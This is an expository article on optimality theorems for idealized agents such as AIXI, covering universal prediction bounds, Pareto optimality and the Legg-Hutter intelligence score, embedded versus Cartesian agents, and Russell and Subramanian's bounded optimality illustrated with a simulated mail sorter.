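# Optimality theorems for idealized agents, and what they leave unsaid about agents that are part of their world

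## What an optimality theorem says about an agent

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed. An optimality theorem is a proof that one way of choosing does at least as well as its rivals, by a stated measure and under stated conditions. The best-known optimality theorems concern AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but other theorems are closer to engineering and describe the best program for a particular machine.

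AIXI also serves as a yardstick for other agents. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, its guarantee underlies the Legg-Hutter score, which rates an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments and tasks, giving more weight to simple ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent can also serve as a model of advanced AI, largely because the theorems assume that the agent is outside the world it acts on, whereas a real machine runs on hardware inside it.

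### Actions, percepts and value

The theorems all use the same model of how an agent interacts with the world. At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far.

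A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept for every history and action. Under these definitions, the latest percept need not contain all the information the agent needs, and the agent may be unable to undo its mistakes.

To compare policies one needs a single number for each, and that number is the value. Rewards that continue for ever may add up to infinity, so theorists discount them: a reward at step $k$ counts with a factor $\gamma_k$, and the factors have a finite sum. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a history $h$ is then

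$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h\right],$$

where $t$ is the current step, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of all discount factors from $t$ onwards. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. With the common choice $\gamma_k = 0.99^k$, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the weight, and the agent is nearly indifferent to whatever comes later.

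An agent's behavior depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gives the example of a run of chess games in which each step is a move and only a win earns a reward. An agent that maximizes only the reward for its next move plays very badly.

If the agent knows its environment, the best policy is simply the one with the highest value. Hutter finds this unremarkable, since assuming a known environment removes the problem. Defining the best policy becomes difficult when the agent does not know which environment it is in.

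### Betting on several environments at once

The Bayesian answer is to start with a collection of candidate environments, give each a weight, and plan against the weighted average. This average is the mixture. In the notation of *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for a class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments with weights $w(\nu)$,

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

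The expression $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The actions come after the double bar because the mixture takes them as given rather than predicting them. Each percept shifts weight from the hypotheses that gave it a low probability to those that gave it a high one.

Suppose an agent faces a box with a left and a right button. Under hypothesis L, which has weight 2/3, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under hypothesis R, which has weight 1/3, the rewards are swapped. For a single press, the left button has an expected reward of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 and the right button has 1/3, so the agent presses left. But the choice depends on the rewards as well as the weights. If the left button gave only 0.4 under L, its expected reward would drop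 to about 0.27, and the agent would do better to press right, even though R is less probable.

If the agent gets two presses, at the original stakes and without discounting, it can expect a total reward of 4/3 by committing to press left twice. It can expect 5/3 if it presses left and waits for the first percept before choosing again. With probability 2/3 it sees a reward of 1, presses left again and collects 2 in total; with probability 1/3 it sees a reward of 0, switches and collects 1.

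Hutter discusses a harsher version, in which the first press settles all rewards forever. Left is still the best choice under the mixture, but if R is true, the agent receives nothing for the rest of its life. An agent can therefore be optimal for its mixture and do as badly as possible in the world it is actually in. Hutter's point is that no policy does well in both worlds.

### The definition of AIXI

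AIXI is the optimal policy for one very large mixture. With $m$ as the last step of the agent's life, its action at step $t$ is

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\bigl[r_t+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right, where the last sum is the mixture and $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is the weight of each environment. $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a fixed universal machine, a reference computer that can run every program. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes 20 more bits to describe than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight. (The weights 2/3 and 1/3 in the example fit two hypotheses whose descriptions differ by one bit, if there are no others.) A prior of this kind, which gives every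 computable hypothesis some weight and simpler ones more, is called a universal prior. It depends on the choice of universal machine. Hutter regards this dependence as slight, while Leike regards it as serious.

The square brackets contain the total reward from now to the end. Maxima and sums alternate to the left of the brackets. Each sum averages over the percepts that might come next, and each maximum picks the best action given the earlier percepts. This is the calculation from the two-press example, carried out over all possible futures up to step $m$. It favors exploration to the extent that the information gained is likely to increase later reward. Variants can drop the reward signal, as *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does by replacing the reward sum with a general utility function over histories.

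In one sense AIXI's optimality needs no proof, because Hutter defined AIXI as the agent with the highest expected reward under its mixture. He offers "optimal by construction" as one legitimate way to regard it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the corresponding result fairly trivial for the same reason. The more important theorems connect this expected reward to what AIXI achieves in its actual environment.

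### Why no program can compute AIXI

The class $\mathcal{M}$ in the formula contains every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable. This means that some program can produce rising estimates that approach each probability, but the estimates don't show how far they are from the true value. An example is the probability that a randomly chosen program prints a given string. One can run all programs side by side and, whenever one finishes printing the string, add that program's probability of being chosen to a total. The total never falls, but one cannot generally tell whether it is complete, because there is no general way to know which of the remaining programs will still print the string.

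The mixture over this class is lower semicomputable. AIXI's policy is harder to compute, and Leike proves by contradiction that no program can do it. If a program could, then one could write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives reward 0 while the agent's actions match the program's, and gives reward 1 forever after the first mismatch. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in the mixture.

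In this environment, AIXI follows its own policy and receives only zero rewards. As the mixture learns to predict the rewards of this behaviour, the value AIXI expects from continuing falls towards 0 and eventually drops below $w$. The hypothesis that describes the true environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight has not fallen. Under that hypothesis, departing from the policy earns a reward of 1 forever, which makes departing worth at least $w$. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected value, so it departs, which means the program did not compute its policy.

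Accepting slightly less expected value than AIXI's makes a policy much easier to compute. Leike shows that for any margin above zero, there is a policy that stays within that margin of AIXI's expected value and that an ordinary program can approach in the limit. One can stop the program at any time and take its provisional answer, which is correct if the program has run long enough, but there is no general way to tell how long that is.

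Leike also corrects the formula. Some lower semicomputable hypotheses leave a positive probability that the percepts stop, and the sum above counts only futures that last until step $m$. An agent using the formula would therefore choose a tiny reward in a world that continues with no further rewards over a reward of 1 followed by the end of the world. Leike's definition of value avoids this by counting each reward as it arrives.

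### Four choices behind every theorem

Calling an agent "optimal" is meaningful only if we specify which agents it is compared with, in which environments, how those environments are weighted, and what computing power is available. Leike lists eight notions of optimality for a policy. The table compares three of them with bounded optimality, which means being the best program that a given machine can run in given environments.

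| Notion | Agents compared | Environments | Weighting | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | all policies | one, already known | none needed | unlimited |
| Bayes optimality, as for AIXI | all policies | all lower semicomputable ones | $2^{-K}$ | unlimited |
| Asymptotic optimality | all policies | every member of a class | none: the value must approach the best possible in each | unlimited |
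| Bounded optimality | programs that one machine can run | a given set | given odds | that machine's |

Changing the entry in any column can change which agent is optimal. Swapping the weights in the button example changes the best press from left to right. "All policies" includes policies that no program can carry out, so an agent that nobody can build can be optimal. A theorem without a weighting must give a weaker guarantee in some other way. For example, asymptotic optimality constrains only the distant future, so an agent can waste any finite stretch of time and still be asymptotically optimal.

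Theorists deliberately ignore limits on computing power, although this looks like the least realistic of these choices. With unlimited computation, an agent could solve chess by searching the whole tree of moves. Hutter observes that driving a car would not become trivial, and he wanted to isolate the difficulty that remains.

### The player and the inhabitant

The table has no column for the assumption that agent and environment are distinct and affect each other only through actions and percepts, because that assumption is part of the action-percept loop itself. Hutter models agent and environment as two computing machines joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. The environment can send the agent unfavorable percepts, but it cannot read the agent's memory, slow down its calculations or rewrite its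 policy. This separation is called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's division of mind from matter.

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what the boundary does. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so the world can damage her and she can alter herself. Even comparing her options is harder to define, because her action is itself a fact about the world she is reasoning about.

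Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she acts on. That world computes her, can change her and is larger than she is. AIXI is in Alexei's position. Wyeth and Hutter accept this description in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and call the original AIXI agent a Cartesian dualist. Dualism is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, as Everitt, Leike and Hutter note in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), but it is often false of agents in the real world.

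The boundary between agent and environment also supports realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses to which the agent gives weight. This assumption fails for AIXI if the world contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues that the first one's environment then lies outside its class of hypotheses, because AIXI's own policy is not lower semicomputable. Theorems that assume realizability no longer apply in that case. The assumption otherwise seems mild for AIXI, since Leike points out that quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories and no evidence suggests an incomputable universe.

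This problem affects predictions less than actions. Even if none of its hypotheses is true, a Bayesian predictor's accumulated loss never exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight $2^{-K}$ by more than about $K$ bits. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the optimality results for AIXI's actions do require realizability.

Three views of these theorems compete. Hutter and others defend the universal agent as the standard for measuring and understanding real systems. Advocates of bounded optimality ask only for the best program that a given machine can run. Demski and Garrabrant hold that a theory of advanced agents has to begin with Emmy, the agent inside its world. They object to AIXI because such an agent faces problems of a different kind, not because nobody can run AIXI.

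## The case for the universal agent as a standard

Driving a car would stay difficult even with unlimited computing power because, Hutter argues, the problem is hard even to define. The rules of chess define a win, but no comparable rules specify what a car may meet on the road or how good each outcome would be. Hutter concludes that artificial intelligence as a whole still lacks a definition of its problem, and he proposes AIXI as that definition. Researchers would first state what an ideal agent does and then look for programs that come close to it with a practical amount of computation. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg (2011) applies the same reasoning to measurement, arguing that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build it cannot reliably track their progress.

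AIXI's defenders think it suits this role because it leaves so little to choose. It assumes only that a computable process generates the percepts. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes more, for instance that the latest percept contains everything relevant about the past. Hutter says the theory has no adjustable parameters, while *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* more cautiously calls it "nearly parameter-free". The main remaining choices are the universal machine and the discount factors, and *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that no discounting scheme is uniquely correct.

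A standard also needs evidence that the ideal agent performs well. That evidence is very good for prediction but much more mixed for action.

### How few mistakes a universal predictor makes

AIXI's method of learning comes from Ray Solomonoff, who published a general theory of prediction in 1964. A predictor sees a sequence one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. Solomonoff's predictor uses a mixture over all computable sources, weighted by a universal prior. In 1978 he proved an upper bound on its total error. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this bound as the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity.

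Let $\mu$ be the true source and $w$ its prior weight. Let $\mu_t(x)$ be the true probability that symbol $x$ comes next at step $t$, and $\xi_t(x)$ the probability that the mixture gives it. In the version in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, the bound is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{x}\bigl(\xi_t(x)-\mu_t(x)\bigr)^2\right]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is $w$ times the true probability. The mixture therefore gives every sequence, however long, at least $w$ times its true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's probability never exceeds $\ln(1/w)$. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum with one contribution per step, each at least as large as the squared error at that step, so the squared errors add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$.

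If the true source has a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, the total expected squared error over an infinite sequence is at most $20\ln 2$, or about 13.9. This total includes the squared error in the probability of each possible symbol at every step. In a binary sequence, the squared errors for 0 and 1 are equal, so counting only one of them halves the bound to about 6.9. Some versions of the theorem, including the one in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), have this factor of 1/2.

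Suppose the predictor's probability for a one is off by 0.1. That step uses up 0.02 of the 13.9, so on average there can be at most about 690 steps with an error that large. The theorem does not restrict when they occur. The limit also grows with the complexity of the source. If the shortest description takes a million bits, the limit rises to about 690,000, which is too high to be useful for a short sequence.

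If the source is deterministic, we can bound the number of mistakes the predictor makes. Leike points out that whenever it predicts the wrong symbol, it gave the right one a probability of at most 1/2. Each mistake therefore at least halves the probability that the mixture gives to the sequence so far. In the example, that probability never falls below $2^{-20}$, so the predictor makes at most 20 mistakes. However, Leike notes that the probability the predictor gives to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

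When the source is noisy, even a predictor that knows the true odds makes mistakes, so the fair comparison is with that informed predictor. Under Leike's bound, again with a weight of $2^{-20}$, if the informed predictor is expected to make 10,000 mistakes, the universal one is expected to make at most about 1,080 more. If the informed predictor is expected to make a million, the excess is at most about 10,600, or roughly 1%. The excess can keep growing only if some outcomes are close to a coin toss. If the true probabilities in a sequence of zeros and ones always differ from 1/2 by at least 0.1, the expected excess never exceeds about 139 mistakes.

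No predictor succeeds on every sequence. Leike describes how to defeat any given predictor by always choosing the next symbol to be the one it rates less likely. The predictor then never gives the actual symbol a probability above 1/2, and its errors add up without limit. If a program computes the predictor, a slightly longer program can compute this sequence. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence, so only an incomputable predictor can satisfy Solomonoff's bound, as *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) also reports.

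The universal standard has solid support for prediction, even if the universal machine is changed. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such a change alters the number of mistakes only by a constant. They know of no comparable result for AIXI.

### Learning the value of one's own behavior

A predictor's data don't depend on its predictions, but an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, which limits what it can learn.

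The closest counterpart to Solomonoff's theorem is on-policy value convergence. When any policy acts in any environment in the agent's class, the difference between the value that the mixture predicts for the policy and the policy's true value converges to zero with probability 1. The result is called "on-policy" because it covers only the histories that the agent's own behavior produces. Hutter proved a weaker form, and Leike proved the form given here.

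Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. The left lever always pays 0.5. The right lever always pays 1 under a hypothesis with weight 1/200 and always pays 0 under the alternative, with weight 199/200. The agent discounts by $0.99^k$. If it tries the right lever once and then keeps whichever lever is better, its expected value is

$$\frac{1}{200}\times 1+\frac{199}{200}\times 0.99\times 0.5\approx 0.4975.$$

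Pulling the left lever forever is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries the right one. Both hypotheses predict the same payments from the left lever, so their weights never change. The agent estimates the value of its own behavior perfectly from the first step, but if the right lever actually pays 1, the agent misses half of the available reward forever.

On-policy convergence is compatible with this outcome. Leike warns that the agent learns the value of only the actions it takes. The theorem holds for every policy, including one that deliberately picks the worst lever, so it isn't really an optimality result. It does show that AIXI will not stay wrong about how well its own policy performs, provided the true environment is in its class.

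### Pareto optimality and the intelligence score

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that the best policy for a mixture of environments has this property. A policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher weighted average value, because every environment has a positive weight. But the best policy for the mixture already has the highest weighted average, so no such policy exists.

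AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter regards Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

Hutter's stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, also covers rival policies that do slightly worse in some environments to do better in others. A rival's gains and losses relative to the Bayesian policy, each multiplied by the weight of its environment, never add up to a positive total.

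How much protection this gives depends on the weights. Suppose the rival loses value only in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe and gains only in one that takes 20 bits. The first has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so by losing 0.0001 in the simple environment the rival might gain as much as 0.1 in the complex one. If it instead lost value in the complex environment, it could gain at most about a thousandth of that amount in the simple one. The guarantee therefore limits a rival's gains much less in complex environments than in simple ones, and an actual machine may well face a complex one.

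The Legg-Hutter score rests on the same weighted average. Legg and Hutter developed it at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), after surveying many existing definitions and tests. Their informal version is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ at the start of the agent's life. The weights reward breadth, since success in a single environment can never contribute more than the weight of that environment.

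Leike shows that a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest possible intelligence score. The proof takes only a few lines because the weighted total of gains and losses between two policies is the difference between their scores. AIXI's balanced Pareto optimality and its maximal intelligence are therefore equivalent, and both follow directly from its definition, so they are not independent evidence in its favor. Someone who wants to defend AIXI as the standard has to argue that the weighted average captures what people mean by intelligence and that the weights are reasonable.

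No agent can score 1 or 0, because some computable environments always give a reward of 1 and others always give 0. Leike observes that getting the lowest score is as hard as getting the highest, since the worst agent has to understand its environments just as well to avoid every reward. A finite table that lists AIXI's choices for a long enough initial period comes arbitrarily close to the top score, because discounting makes later rewards almost irrelevant, though nobody could compile the table in practice. Legg adds that programs can compute the measure only in the limit, which makes it difficult to turn into a practical test.

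### When the Bayesian agent learns to do as well as possible

Unlike these results, Hutter's self-optimizing theorem guarantees, under one condition, that the agent ends up doing well in the environment it is actually in. The condition is that some policy is self-optimizing for the class of environments, meaning that its value approaches the best possible value in each of them. If such a policy exists, then the best policy for a mixture over that class is also self-optimizing.

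The argument compares shortfalls. Write $V^{*}_{\nu}$ for the best possible value in environment $\nu$, $V^{\xi}_{\nu}$ for the value of the Bayesian policy and $V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}$ for the value of the rival that is known to succeed. Then, for the true environment $\mu$,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}-V^{\xi}_{\mu}\;\le\;\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}w(\nu)\bigl(V^{*}_{\nu}-V^{\tilde\pi}_{\nu}\bigr).$$

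The sum is the rival's average shortfall. The Bayesian policy's average shortfall cannot be larger, because its average value is the highest. Its shortfall in the true environment, multiplied by $w(\mu)$, is one term of that average, and dividing by $w(\mu)$ gives the inequality. If the rival's shortfall vanishes in every environment, so does the right-hand side. For an agent that keeps updating, $w(\mu)$ is the current weight of the true environment, and Hutter shows that with probability 1 this weight does not fall to zero.

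The theorem is useful because we can apply it by finding any policy, however crude, that eventually succeeds, without working out what the Bayesian policy does. But dividing by $w(\mu)$ can make the guarantee very slow to take effect. With a weight of $2^{-20}$, the inequality allows the Bayesian policy a shortfall about a million times the rival's average shortfall.

Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1, so no mistake is permanent. The crude policy acts at random for a while, estimates how the environment responds and then follows the best plan for those estimates. Under Hutter's recipe, a life of a million steps includes on the order of 10,000 random actions, which lose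 at most about 1% of the total reward. As lives get longer, the share of reward lost to estimation errors shrinks at the same rate as the share lost to random actions. Since this policy succeeds in every ergodic Markov decision process, the Bayesian policy for a countable class of them must succeed as well.

For an agent that discounts future rewards, the result also requires that it look further and further ahead as it ages. Discounting by $1/k^2$ meets this condition, but the common choice of $0.99^k$ does not. The two levers show why the condition matters. The agent that discounts by $0.99^k$ never tries the right lever, because the possible gain is worth no more to it later than at the start. An agent with the same beliefs that discounts by $1/k^2$ tries it after about 400 steps, because losing one reward of 0.5 then matters so little compared with all future rewards that even a 1 in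 200 chance of the gain justifies trying the lever.

The theorem does not cover AIXI with its full class of environments. That class includes both versions of the box whose first press settles everything, so no policy can meet the theorem's condition. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists AIXI as Pareto optimal but only a variant of it as self-optimizing. Assuming that the true environment is ergodic does not help, because the theorem concerns an agent whose hypotheses are all ergodic. AIXI also gives weight to worlds in which an experiment could be fatal, so it may avoid the experiment. Leike and Hutter found that, without further assumptions about the universal machine, AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed even in all ergodic Markov decision processes.

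### What defenders claim today

Hutter, Legg, Wyeth and their colleagues restate the case in *From AGI to ASI*. AIXI's score gives forecasts of superintelligence an upper limit that doesn't depend on extrapolating from current systems, which may be very different from future ones. Programs can approach this limit as they get more computing time, although brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for each further step. The theory also lends some support to current methods. Training a large model to predict varied data resembles a limited version of universal prediction, and AIXI's design suggests adding planning to it. The paper describes these arguments as neither complete nor conclusive.

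Some proponents of AIXI as a standard concede that its theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not directly provide a design for an engine. They also allow that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. The comparison is a fair defense against the complaint that nobody can run AIXI. It does less to answer the complaint about the measure, because engineers can check the laws of thermodynamics against real engines, while the universal prior is a choice.

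*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) makes the more modest claim that AIXI is worth understanding well because many research programs in agent foundations start from it, often by identifying what is wrong with it. Agent foundations is a field that studies the mathematics of agents in the hope of making advanced AI safe. For this reason, AIXI is useful in the field even to people who reject it as a model of real machines.

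Wyeth himself uses AIXI as a standard in his search for a theory of embedded agents. He checks whether each candidate theory agrees with AIXI in the special case where agent and environment really are separate. He counts it against a theory if its agent behaves differently there after having had the chance to learn that the separation holds. His own candidate has not yet passed this test. He published a proof that its agent comes close to optimal behavior if it trusts its future self enough, but later added a note that the proof is broken.

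Wyeth also no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly explain how an agent should use limited computing power. An agent with AIXI's computing power would never need a calculator or a scratchpad, or have to decide which calculations are worth the time. He still thinks that studying approximations to AIXI may help.

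## The case for the best program on a given machine

An agent on a real machine has to decide which calculations are worth the time, because the world keeps changing while it calculates. Russell and Subramanian built a theory of optimality around this problem in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They argue that researchers should look for the best program a given machine can run, instead of the best action in each situation. A designer can only choose the program, and the program produces all the agent's calculations and actions.

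### Why the best action is the wrong target

The usual standard in economics and philosophy is perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. Working out that action takes time, so no real agent can meet this standard except in trivial environments. For example, a chess program on a personal computer could in principle find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but under tournament rules it would lose on time long before it finished.

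That program would still be calculatively rational, meaning it eventually finds the action that was best when it started calculating. Russell and Subramanian objected that "eventually" may be 10<sup>50</sup> times too late. Much AI research had aimed at this standard and then tried to make the resulting programs faster. Russell and Subramanian suspected, without proof, that such programs are poor starting points.

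An agent with metalevel rationality carries out, for each decision, whichever calculations lead to the best result after allowing for the time they take. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a standard of this kind in 1971, with chess programs as one application. But choosing the right calculations is also a calculation, and it can be harder than the original problem.

Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), proved how hard it can be to find the best way to divide limited computing time. In one of their examples, a newspaper company has five hours of computing time to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much any amount of computing would save in each city. It does best to spend three hours on the first city and two on the second, but if it had six hours, it should spend all of them on the third. Dividing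 the time in this way is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also quickly solve many other problems that most experts consider intractable. The division would be easy if every extra hour in a city saved less than the hour before, but many algorithms need time to set up before they save anything.

Adding another level of reasoning to choose the calculations raises the same problem again. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes the result as an infinite regress of reasoning problems, each requiring more computation than the last. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, concludes that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for an agent with limited computing power. If the agent cannot calculate what it should do, the question of what it should do then has no answer. But one can still ask which program would do best on average.

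### The definition of bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian describe an agent's behavior by a function from histories of percepts to actions. This is a policy, except that its output can also be "no action yet" while the program is still working. Each program $l$ running on a machine $M$ produces one such policy, $\text{Agent}(l,M)$. The feasible policies are those that at least one program produces on that machine:

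$$\text{Feasible}(M)=\{f \mid f=\text{Agent}(l,M)\text{ for some } l\in\mathcal{L}_M\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run. Feasibility is a stricter condition than computability. A policy is computable if some program eventually returns the right action, but it is feasible only if a program on this machine returns the action on time. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, propose a much weaker requirement for any ideal agent, namely that some program's provisional answers must eventually settle on the right one. AIXI as usually defined fails even this.

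The value of a program, $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$, is the expected utility of what happens when $M$ runs $l$ in a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$ with known probabilities. Here utility is the designer's score for the whole history of the environment, so the agent does not have to receive rewards or represent the score. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

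A given machine must have a best program because, as Russell points out, a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold any one of $2^{2^{26}}$ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess. This is true by definition, as is the claim that AIXI has the highest expected reward, and it doesn't help anyone find the program. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot name the best chess program, and they prove their theorems for much simpler machines.

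Limits on the agent can also change which behavior is rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When players with unlimited computing power play a fixed number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium. Neyman's theorem shows that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are finite automata whose number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian regard this as a result about bounded optimality with limits on memory instead of speed.

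Cognitive scientists use a related idea, resource rationality, to explain why people rely on rules of thumb. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), they include a penalty for thinking in the agent's utility function, whereas Russell and Subramanian restrict the set of programs. Some recent proposals for AI alignment use resource rationality because the people an AI system must be aligned with have limited cognitive abilities.

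### The best program under a deadline

Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a machine that runs a fixed sequence of decision rules. Each rule has a known running time $t_i$ and a known quality $q_i$, the expected utility of the action it recommends. When time runs out or the sequence ends, the machine takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule it has completed. The environment then resets for a new episode.

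If the deadline is known, the best program is a single rule, the one with the highest quality among those that finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount $c$, the best program is again a single rule, the one with the highest $q_i-ct_i$.

Sequences become useful when the deadline is random and a signal announces its arrival. The machine can then run a quick rule first, so that it has an answer ready, and go on to better ones. If the rules are in order of increasing quality, the value of a sequence is

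$$V=\sum_i (q_i-q_{i-1})\,\Pr(\text{deadline after }t_1+\cdots+t_i),\qquad q_0=0.$$

Each rule adds its improvement over the one before, multiplied by the probability that it finishes in time.

Suppose there are three rules with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. If the machine runs all three in order, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds, and the value is

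$$0.2\times0.8+0.3\times0.3+0.2\times0=0.25.$$

The last rule can never finish in time, so dropping it changes nothing. Russell and Subramanian give the first two rules as a bounded-optimal program. The 5-second rule alone does equally well, since it has a quality of 0.5 and finishes in time with probability 0.5. Running the 2-second rule first helps if the deadline comes between 2 and 5 seconds and hurts if it comes between 5 and 7. Each effect is worth 0.06, and they cancel because quality in this example is proportional to running time. If the 2-second rule had a quality of 0.3, the sequence would be worth 0.30, while no single rule would be worth more than 0.25.

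Finding the best sequence requires checking only sequences of increasing quality, but forty rules allow about a trillion of them. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm avoids checking them all by filling in a table of the best value for each possible last rule and finishing time, using shorter sequences to evaluate longer ones. If the forty rules take from 1 to 40 seconds, this requires on the order of 1.3 million steps.

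### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian applied their method to a simulated mail sorter. The machine has to read the postal code on each letter and send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives. Its rules are 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and it can also reject a letter immediately. The simulation assumed that a network running for $t$ seconds has an accuracy of $1-e^{-0.9t}$, which is 59% after one second and 93% after three. The real sorter on which they based the simulation used a single network.

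Utility per second peaked at about six letters a minute for both the best sequence and the best single network. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence's advantage came from rejecting fewer of them.

In another test, letters arrived every 20 seconds on average, and Russell and Subramanian varied how irregular the intervals were. Greater irregularity hardly affected the sequence's performance but increased its lead over the best single network. They infer that an agent with limited computing power should have several default behaviors, from crude to sophisticated. The size of the advantage depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so the 7% does not apply directly to other machines.

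The designer does not need perfect rules. Suppose each learned rule has a quality within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time, and the estimates of quality are accurate to within 0.01. Russell and Subramanian prove that the resulting program is worth at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 less than the bounded-optimal one. The learning in this theorem happens outside the agent, before anyone assembles its program.

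### A universal program for a faster machine

A small change in the machine can change which program is best, so general results about strict bounded optimality are hard to obtain. Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare sorting algorithms, and they solve it by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do the same for agents. A program $l$ is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that, for every rival program $l'$ and every $n>n_0$,

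$$V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ge V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E}).$$

Here $kM$ is a machine $k$ times faster than $M$, $n$ measures the complexity of an environment, and $V^*$ is a program's lowest value in any environment of that complexity. So the program, when run on a faster machine, matches every rival in the worst case. A second definition compares average values instead. For an ordinary computing problem, where only a correct answer counts and sooner is better, the worst-case definition agrees with the usual definition of an optimal algorithm.

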